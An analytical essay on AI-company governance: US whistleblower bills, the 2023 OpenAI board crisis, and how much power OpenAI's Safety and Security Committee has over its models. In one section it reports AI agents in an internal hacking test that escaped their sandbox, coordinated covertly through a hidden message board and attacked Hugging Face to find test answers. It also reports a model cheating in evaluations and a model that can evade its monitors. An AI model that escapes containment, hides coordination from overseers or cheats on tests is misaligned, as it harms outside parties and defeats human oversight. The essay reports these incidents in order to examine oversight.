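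Congress has considered filling the American gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The memo that Aschenbrenner says earned him a warning would fit the security provision almost exactly. The provision on failure to respond would help the engineer whose managers wanted to release the model first and repair it later, even if nobody had broken any other law.

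In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, with 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. Grassley, a Republican, will lose his committee chairmanship, but a bill with supporters in both parties has a reasonable chance of being reintroduced.

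The New York City Council is considering a proposal from its speaker, Julie Menin, to give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that AI companies pay after a reported violation, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. An Anthropic employee with millions of dollars in shares at stake would need a very large reward to gain financially, and a city's fines may not provide one. The money could matter more to contractors and junior staff, who have less to lose and often do much of the testing.

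At the council's hearing on 5 October, Coxon said he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) reported that Morgan Dwyer, representing OpenAI, told the council that companies should not train models unless they could make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. An OpenAI employee who believes the company is training a model without such a case can now cite the company's own public standard to a director.

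## Whether directors can prevail over a chief executive

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's outside directors received complaints about the chief executive, Sam Altman, and acted on them. The board dismissed him on Friday 17 November. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal were leaving, although nobody had outvoted them and no court had ruled against them.

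These directors had much of what reformers ask for. They controlled the company through a nonprofit, investors had no right to replace them, and the three outsiders among them held no shares. Yet the dismissal did not last, which suggests that legal power and financial independence are not enough to restrain a chief executive.

### How four directors came to have a majority

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. The investor Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left during the year. Three of the remaining six worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for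 Security and Emerging Technology.

Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. After departures shrank the board from nine to six, a majority took four votes instead of five, and Sutskever and the three outside directors had four. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a copy of sworn testimony from October 2025, he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible until the departures left a majority "not obviously friendly with Sam". Adding two directors who trusted Altman could have protected him, because four votes would not have been a majority on a board of eight.

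The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* reports that Toner testified that a starting point for Altman's dismissal was when Sutskever confided in her. The outside directors then asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

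Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

The outside directors also had complaints. Toner said they learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. She said in 2024 that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the courtroom that McCauley described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behavior.

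### From Friday to Tuesday

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call, a few minutes before it took effect. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. The board gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as a director, expecting him to stay on as president, but he resigned within hours. Several senior researchers also resigned, including Jakub Pachocki, who is now chief scientist.

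By Saturday investors were pressing for Altman's return, and the board was reportedly discussing it. Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without him and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. The directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge. Sutskever said that he opposed the idea, that Toner was the most supportive of it, and that the talks ended almost immediately. Toner publicly disputed his account of her role, according to Marketing AI Institute.

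The board had made Murati interim chief executive, but by Sunday she was trying to rehire Altman. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, after two other candidates reportedly turned them down. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, then announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group.

On Monday 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and apologised for his part in the dismissal. Many employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of $86 billion. The crisis put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman came back.

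Under Tuesday's settlement, Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director. D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Microsoft gained an observer seat. Altman also agreed to an independent investigation, and Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Altman wrote in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that OpenAI "didn't lose a single employee".

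### What the people involved say about it

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings but not the full report. The law firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. Altman rejoined the board the same day, and three new directors joined it.

Most of the other evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Musk asked for tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's restructuring, and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Most of the main figures testified at the trial, which was held in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) covered Altman's testimony.

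| Who | Reason to favor one side | Their account |
|---|---|---|
| Toner | Defending her own decision | Altman kept directors uninformed and resisted oversight |
| McCauley | Defending her own decision | Directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what he told them |
| Sutskever | Supported the dismissal, then the return; held a stake of about $7 billion by 2026 | Altman lied to executives, but the board was inexperienced and rushed the process |
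| Murati | Supplied evidence against Altman, then backed his return | He sowed distrust and was sometimes deceptive |
| Altman | Defending his job and reputation | There were misunderstandings, and he "was not trying to deceive the board" |
| Taylor | Joined the board in the settlement that restored Altman | Trust had broken down, and the old board had acted in good faith |
| WilmerHale | Hired by the new board | The directors were entitled to dismiss Altman, but his conduct did not require it |

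Nobody in the table claims that the old directors acted in bad faith or lacked the authority to dismiss Altman. WilmerHale concluded that their short public statement accurately described their decision and reasons, but criticised them for acting in a hurry, without telling important stakeholders in advance, and without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" that the board had claimed in its announcement.

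Accounts of whether safety concerns led to the decision appear to conflict. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Taylor called it "simply a breakdown in trust", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Yet Toner complained of inaccurate information about safety processes, and McCauley doubted that the board could supervise the commercial company when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Both accounts can be true. The directors thought that Altman might not tell them if a model were dangerous, though they do not seem to have thought that any particular model was.

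WilmerHale's conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" also leaves open whether the board had good reason to remove him, because a board can usually dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct doesn't require it. If Taylor and Summers had decided that Altman had to leave, they would have reopened the crisis that their appointment had just ended. That is a reason for caution about the review, but it is not evidence that they were biased. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

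The trial also left open whether Altman had misled his directors, because the jury decided on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The judge had already dropped a claim about breach of fiduciary duty in 2025.

Musk's lawyers had also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofits. They asked him to assume that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion supports the directors' view of their job, but it is not evidence that Altman did either thing, and Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000.

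### Did the directors lack evidence they could publish?

Perhaps the directors had a good case but could not show it to anyone. If so, people who had seen the evidence should have supported the board, and others should have asked to see it.

Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Employees had little information beyond the public statement, which could have described anything from fraud to a quarrel. The directors had a reason to keep quiet, since most of their screenshots came from Murati, who still worked at the company and was running it that weekend.

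More information might have won over some employees, but Murati and Sutskever, the board's two main sources, knew the evidence better than anyone and still ended up supporting Altman's return.

The evidence in Sutskever's 52-page memo was also weaker than its length suggests. OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about it in his deposition. Sutskever had claimed that Altman was pushed out of his previous job, at the startup investor Y Combinator, for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, and he had not checked it with that executive. He also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the company's safety review, though the memo covered a dispute about that. When asked why he had not spoken to several people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

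Sutskever said he had learned that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". His memo suggested people for the directors to interview, but he didn't know whether they had. Confidentiality was therefore only part of the directors' difficulty. They also had not turned their evidence into something they could safely publish, such as a short report by an outside lawyer who had interviewed the witnesses and heard Altman's reply.

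Much of the evidence has come out since then and Altman is still chief executive, but this is a poor test of whether directors can prevail. By 2026 he had run the company successfully for years after the crisis, and directors chosen since the settlement had little reason to reopen the dispute.

### Did they lack allies?

Alternatively, the directors may have lost because they had not won anyone over beforehand. If so, we would expect support to have collapsed first among the people they surprised, and a better-prepared board might have prevailed with the same evidence.

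Much of what happened that weekend fits this. Microsoft had almost no notice, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, as Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) notes. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". McCauley testified that directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning staff and saying there had been "an evil coup". The board had nobody of similar standing to call those employees and explain its side.

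The directors chose Murati as interim chief executive, but she wanted Altman back. She had talked with Sutskever about removing Altman "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The directors may have assumed that because she complained about Altman in private, she would oppose him in public. During the crisis Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026).

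Seeking allies would have been risky, because anyone the directors told might have told Altman. Sutskever feared that Altman would then stop the discussions, and because the majority was exactly four, Altman needed to change only one director's mind. This justifies some secrecy, but the directors could have called Nadella an hour before the announcement or made sure that Murati would stay in the job under pressure.

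Outside directors are also badly placed to compete with a chief executive for employees' loyalty. Altman worked with the staff every day, while Sutskever said he had dealt with Toner and McCauley infrequently in 2023 and saw McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings.

### Could any board have withstood the departures?

The most pessimistic explanation is that the directors would have had to give in however well they prepared, even with strong evidence and a loyal interim chief executive. On this view, a company whose value lies in its researchers can't survive if they all leave, so its board can't enforce any decision that nearly all of them reject.

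The letter strongly supports this view, since 745 of 770 employees, about 97%, signed it. Their threat to leave was also credible because they had somewhere to go. Altman wrote afterward that Microsoft had been "ready to welcome all of us".

Fewer people would probably have left than signed the letter, because even an employee who thought the board was right could have had good reasons to sign. For example, an employee might have hoped to sell $1 million of shares in the coming sale. The sale would probably go ahead if Altman returned, but the shares might become almost worthless if most colleagues left. Signing made his return more likely and did not oblige anyone to resign. Refusing to sign could be awkward if he came back, and Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support him.

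The order of events also counts against this explanation. The board was reportedly discussing Altman's return on Saturday, two days before the letter and before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. On Tuesday, Altman still had to accept an investigation, leave D'Angelo in place and stay off the board himself. These concessions were modest, and he rejoined the board less than four months later, but he would not have needed to make them if the directors had been completely powerless.

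The lack of allies therefore seems to explain the board's defeat best, and the failure to gather publishable evidence made allies harder to find. By Monday it may well have been impossible for any board to hold out, but that was much less certain on Friday morning, because most employees had not yet taken a side. Altman wrote after his return that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me".

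Giving in could also have been right for the mission. The likely alternative that weekend was that Altman and most of OpenAI's staff would move to Microsoft and build much the same models without a nonprofit board above them. Giving in could therefore have been right even if Toner was correct in principle that a mission to benefit humanity could require letting the company fail.

### Whether the board was wrong to dismiss him

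People can think the board was wrong to fire Altman without believing he was always honest. Critics can point out that the directors fired him based on a memo that relied mostly on one colleague, and never asked him for his side. The directors also put at risk the jobs and savings of hundreds of people who had done nothing wrong. They had no reliable successor, and within about a day they were discussing a merger with a competitor.

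Toner's position was also awkward, because her own seat was in question when she took part in removing Altman. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving.

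In the directors' defence, that episode might also have made them less willing to wait. If Toner had left and an ally of Altman had taken her seat, the four votes against him would have fallen to three out of six. Her article may have been unwise, but directors have reason to worry when a chief executive discusses removing one of the few people able to supervise him.

The stronger argument for the directors is that they could not do their job with a chief executive they did not believe. A nonprofit's directors don't have to prove misconduct to a criminal standard before losing confidence in its chief executive. Four people who worked closely with Altman have testified under oath that he was dishonest or withheld information. Their accounts were not entirely independent, since Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, but Toner and McCauley also described things they had experienced themselves.

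On the evidence now public, the directors had reasonable grounds to lose confidence in Altman, but not good enough reasons to dismiss him the way they did. They could have put him on paid leave, announced an investigation by an outside firm, and promised to publish its conclusions within six weeks. Altman would have had time to campaign for his return, but he did that anyway. Employees who thought the board was being unfair would at least have had the firm's conclusions to wait for.

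### Legal power without followers

Toner and McCauley would have scored well on the questions about a board seat that cover votes and whether the chief executive could remove them, but worse on the one about information. Even good answers to all four questions would not have shown whether anyone at the company would follow the board's decision.

After Sutskever changed his mind and signed the staff letter, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still had three of the board's four votes. They could lawfully have refused to resign and appointed a third interim chief executive. Altman came back because the directors agreed to it after the people they needed to run the company refused to work for anyone else.

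The outside directors owned no shares, so they may not have realised how the dismissal would look to employees who were counting on the share sale. This may have contributed to the directors' defeat.

OpenAI's board also lost experience in the settlement that took a long time to replace. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at the company until 2024, testified that she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left. OpenAI created new board committees and an anonymous hotline for employees to report concerns, but around the same time the board lost some of the people best able to understand those concerns.

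Delaying a model's release disrupts employees less than dismissing a popular chief executive. When a release is delayed, employees keep their jobs, their colleagues and most of the value of their shares, and they don't have to decide quickly whether to side with the board or the chief executive. Directors might therefore win a dispute over a release even if they would lose one over dismissing the chief executive, unless the chief executive threatens to resign over the release.

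## Whether a board committee can stop a model

OpenAI's directors have delayed models. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). This fits the idea that directors can delay a release more easily than they can dismiss a chief executive.

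On the same day, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an AI agent in a training run left a note for other agents on one of OpenAI's servers. The note started a message board, and two months later hundreds of agents that shared such a board broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI never planned to release the model most responsible, so a committee that judged only releases might not have stopped it.

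### How Altman left the committee

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024, as several of the company's best-known safety researchers were leaving. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman, and Sam Altman. Five employees also sat on the committee, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of security, so six of the nine original members were Altman or people who worked for him. Paul Nakasone joined in June.

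At first, OpenAI's safety committee could only make recommendations to the full board, after a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. A group like this can be useful, since employees know where the problems are. But it could hardly restrain managers, because most of its members were managers.

The review led to a change in the committee in September 2024. Kolter became chair, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were the other members, and Altman and the employees left. The Decoder reported that senior managers would brief the four members on safety evaluations before major releases, and that the four, together with the full board, could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their concerns. The four had reportedly already reviewed o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models.

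heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned how independent the committee could be when all its members also sat on OpenAI's board. This is normal for a board committee, whose members are supposed to be independent of managers, not of the other directors. D'Angelo had also voted to dismiss Altman less than a year earlier, so OpenAI had not simply picked Altman's friends.

After the 2025 restructuring, the committee belonged to the OpenAI Foundation under the terms agreed with the attorneys general. It still had four members in November 2025. Kolter said that month, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues". His examples were a chatbot that harmed people's mental health and the possible use of AI to make weapons. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 brought the membership to five, if nobody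 had left.

### What the committee can order and what it can find out

The committee can require OpenAI Group to reduce a risk and can halt a release if necessary. According to Not For Private Gain, a contract should also give the committee a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or the resolution in which the Foundation's directors set out the committee's authority.

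Without these documents, it is hard to know how early in a model's development the committee can step in. Restarting a large training run is arguably a safety decision, and so is testing the hacking skills of a model the company will never release. If the contract covers such decisions, the committee could have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI". That seems broad enough to include these decisions, but the company could still bring the committee only finished models.

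OpenAI's managers make most of these decisions first. Under its Preparedness Framework, a staff group, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders then decide what to do, and the committee oversees them. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, wrote that the committee has the final say on releases. Both descriptions can be true if managers can release a model only when the committee does not object.

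The committee gets most of its information from managers' briefings, but it can ask for more, and Kolter can also attend meetings of OpenAI Group's board. Kolter testified that the committee's questions or requests for data before a final review had delayed a model "many other times". These may matter more than the two formal requests, because a director can delay a release by asking for a missing test result, without accusing anyone.

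But the directors need time to ask good questions. Kolter testified at the trial that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). If the committee's five members each spent a day a week on its work, their time would add up to that of one full-time employee. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff to help the directors supervise the company, although the Foundation had hired several people to give out grants. A lack of staff would be fairly easy to fix, because OpenAI has to supply the Foundation with the people and resources it reasonably needs.

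Managers can also reorganise the teams the committee relies on. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of press reports. A committee without its own staff would find it hard to tell whether the new arrangement works as well as the old one. Nobody has said whether OpenAI consulted the committee.

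The committee has told the public very little about its work. The most informative account so far is Kolter's testimony, which he gave because Elon Musk had sued, but it did not make public which two models the committee had delayed, for how long, or why. By 11 September, Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's request for his views.

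### The tests that OpenAI did not stop

The July attack began in a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into computer systems. The company ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software from an internal server. They found ways to leave messages for each other on this server and to make it contact the internet for them.

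OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, security response staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. On 4 July, the agents overloaded and crashed the server. OpenAI repaired it, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests within days. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

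The agents soon built another one. On 11 July they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day.

OpenAI could have prevented the attack by stopping the tests on 27 June or by not restarting them in July. There is no public evidence that anyone took either decision to the committee, or that its members knew about the message board. A committee responsible for safety practices ought to have heard, before the tests resumed, that models had repeatedly got out of their sandbox. This was much more serious than the odd server events that a security team can't always consult directors about.

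OpenAI already had a system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it was not running on these tests. The company later found that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The directors could have asked managers for a list of every test that ran without monitoring, much as an audit committee asks about unaudited accounts. They did not need to understand the server to ask this, though the question is easier to think of in hindsight.

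OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the committee was overseeing its review of the attack. The company said it was regularly briefing the committee on strict new controls, which had slowed its research. A week later, it promised to take the finished review to the committee.

The long account that OpenAI published on 26 August does not mention the committee. In it, OpenAI promises clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must normally pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No group of part-time directors could act that fast, so employees should have the power to stop a run. But a restart can nearly always wait until the next morning, so OpenAI could require the committee's consent for one after a serious incident without making anyone less safe. In July 2026, such a rule might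 have brought the message board to the directors' attention.

### Who decided on the pauses and releases

The table lists the large decisions OpenAI made about its models in the ten weeks after the attack, along with the two earlier decisions to let the tests continue.

| Date in 2026 | What prompted the decision | What OpenAI did | Who is known to have decided | The committee's known part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
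| 27 June | Suspicious activity by agents in a hacking test | Let the test continue | Security responders advised it | None |
| About 7 July | Repair of the server that agents had crashed | Restarted the tests | Nobody named | None |
| 19–21 July | An alarm, then the link to Hugging Face | Stopped the tests, locked away the main model, began a review | Nobody named | Oversaw the review and received briefings |
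| 7 August | Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules | Nobody named | Undisclosed |
| Announced 18 August | The July attack and Astra's abilities | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest run | Nobody named | Undisclosed |
| 28 August | New security requirements in place | Restarted the largest run | Nobody named | Undisclosed |
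| 3 September | OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient | Released GPT-6 Astra | Nobody named | Had the final say, but its decision is undisclosed |
| By 25 September | Further incidents, including an agent that reached an outside chatbot | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | Nobody named | Undisclosed |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" | Did not release it | Nobody named | Undisclosed |

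As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the committee appears to have explained the committee's role in any of the later decisions. The company usually wrote that "we" had decided, which could mean Altman, a group of managers, the directors, or all of them.

The August decisions began with Astra, which was OpenAI's next major model at the time. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and attack them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the longer pause that followed, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also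 shifted resources to safety.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. Amelia Glaese, a research vice president, presented the finding to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Having a manager do this would be normal even if the directors had been closely involved.

Not For Private Gain objects to the order in which OpenAI acted. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised to update the document before any model became critical, because it did not yet describe the safeguards such a model would need. OpenAI rated Astra critical without making the update, and had restarted its largest training run four days before it announced the rating. The company had said in August that it would rewrite the framework. A committee that wanted to use its authority could have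 insisted on seeing the new standard first, because otherwise managers set the standard and judge whether they have met it at about the same time.

OpenAI did have good evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company gave both models the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the July attack, and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of trials, and Astra never did.

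But Astra is also harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers tell it to try. OpenAI had learned in July how much it needed those monitors. Releasing a better-behaved model that is harder to monitor may have been the right choice, and directors with a duty to the mission are there to make such choices. The committee had the power to refuse the release, so its members either accepted the trade-off or never properly considered it.

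OpenAI paused again within four weeks of restarting its largest run. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links this pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI has since presented the pause as a costly choice, made without knowing whether its competitors were being as careful. It probably was costly, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a push to improve security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

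The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest of these to the committee's main job. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model but held it back after testing because of safety concerns. If the committee requested the delay, it would be at least the third formal delay the committee has requested. If managers decided before asking the committee, they deserve the credit, though they may have expected the committee to object.

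### Directors' committees and managers' councils

Most AI companies leave decisions about particular models to a council of managers. A council has advantages over a committee of directors because its members work at the company full time, understand the tests, and can meet within the hour. But the chief executive can usually overrule them, replace them, or abolish the council, and their pay and promotion depend on the people whose plans they are judging. Directors on a committee have their own legal duties, and the chief executive can't dismiss them.

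OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed powerful models before either company released them. Mira Murati testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. This was apparently the Deployment Safety Board. Murati did not believe him, according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Altman told the court that he had not tried to deceive OpenAI's directors.

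If Murati was right, the council's authority depended on managers choosing to send it their models. A board committee has the same problem, since it can't review a model it hasn't heard about. But misleading the committee should be much riskier for a manager than misleading a colleague, because directors are responsible for the company.

Google DeepMind and Meta also rely on managers. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council and a separate council for the risks of highly capable AI, both made up of senior staff. Meta's 2025 policy on frontier models leaves the decision about a dangerous model to senior managers. Neither Alphabet's nor Meta's risk committee is known to be able to veto a particular model.

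The two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, seem to owe their seats to the trust rather than the founders, which is a good start. The Standard's report on Anthropic's listing documents mentions no power for the committee to hold back a model. Without that power, the two would need at least two more votes on the seven-member board to stop one. Neither made his career in AI, so they would also depend on others to interpret test results.

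Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives directors a role in such decisions, but gives managers the main one. Under the October 2024 version, which the company has since rewritten, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate and told the board and the trust before going ahead. The board approved changes to the policy itself, after consulting the trust.

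Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. It also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, and told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any security incident. Outsiders know even less about the role Anthropic's committee played than about the role of OpenAI's, since Kolter has at least testified about his committee. This may be partly because Anthropic's committee is so new.

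### Two explanations for the same pauses

People who trust OpenAI's structure can point to the pauses. While preparing to sell shares to the public, the company twice held back work on its most valuable products, and then declined to release a finished model. Its managers knew that a committee with the power to refuse would review the next release, and that the committee's chair understood the technology. Managers in this position have good reason to fix problems before the committee finds them, so an effective committee might seldom need to issue an order. Christiano also wrote that he was "encouraged" by how seriously the committee's other members took the risk of losing control of AI, though he had only just joined.

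On the other view, OpenAI's managers acted only after their models had done damage, and the committee had little to do with their decisions. The first pause came after an attack on another company, and the second after further incidents. When he resigned, David Robinson wrote that OpenAI's habit of learning from failures after release "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. If oversight had worked well, somebody would presumably have refused to restart the tests in early July, when only OpenAI's own systems had been harmed.

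The skeptics are more convincing about the July attack. The danger came from an internal test, and no evidence has emerged that the committee supervised such tests before the attack, though it may have been excellent at reviewing finished models. The committee's role in the review came too late to help Hugging Face.

The later decisions are much harder to judge. OpenAI mentioned the committee in July, when it needed to reassure people, and left it out of the main August and September announcements. The omission is a little suspicious, because saying that the directors had ordered the pause would have impressed regulators and future shareholders. But companies rarely explain which committee approved a product, and OpenAI might have preferred to present the pause as its own idea, especially if the committee had forced it on reluctant managers.

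Kolter's testimony does not settle the matter either, because he gave it before any of these events. It shows that the committee could obtain a delay by May 2026, but not how the committee behaved in the much harder months that followed, when a delay could hold up the company's largest training run.

### What OpenAI could disclose

For each decision in the table, OpenAI could publish the dates when managers learned of the problem, when they told the committee, and when managers and the committee each decided what to do. This would reveal no technical secrets. If the committee heard about the message board in June and asked managers to stop the tests, its members were doing their job and somebody ignored them. If they first heard about it on 20 July, the company went nearly two months without telling its safety committee.

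The same dates would help show how much credit the committee deserves for the August pause. It would deserve most of the credit if it demanded the pause on 25 July, before managers had proposed one, but little if it received a finished plan in mid-August. For Astra's release, OpenAI would also need to say whether the members had seen the findings on monitoring before they let it go ahead.

Not For Private Gain has asked for much of this, along with the committee's budget and staff numbers and the contract that defines a safety and security decision. It wants OpenAI to include the answers in its annual public report on its mission. The first report was due around the end of October 2026. The contract would be especially useful because it would show whether the committee can intervene in training and internal tests or mainly judges releases.

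Other investigations are unlikely to answer these questions. METR and Redwood Research studied why the agents attacked Hugging Face, not what the directors knew. Apollo Research is studying OpenAI's models and safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo's terms let it publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, but an employee's account of what the committee knew could easily remain private.

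MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders asked the administration for an independent investigation of the July attack. An investigator with access to the committee's minutes could quickly establish the dates. The attorneys general could also ask for them at their regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, though the public might never learn the answer.

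OpenAI could satisfy many of these requests by saying that the committee had reviewed and supported every decision, but this would prove very little, because a committee that always agrees with managers could truthfully say the same. The lack of pushback that Kolter described could mean that managers accepted the committee's authority, or that they wanted the delays anyway. The most persuasive evidence OpenAI could publish is a case in which its managers argued for going ahead with a model and the committee stopped them.

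## What law and public pressure make directors do

Delaware's oversight duty requires directors to monitor serious risks and respond to warnings. If a committee that can stop a model lets it go ahead despite clear warnings, shareholders can in principle sue to make the directors compensate the company. In practice, judges dismiss most such claims, and the best-known exceptions ended in settlements that insurers paid.

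### Two ways to breach the oversight duty

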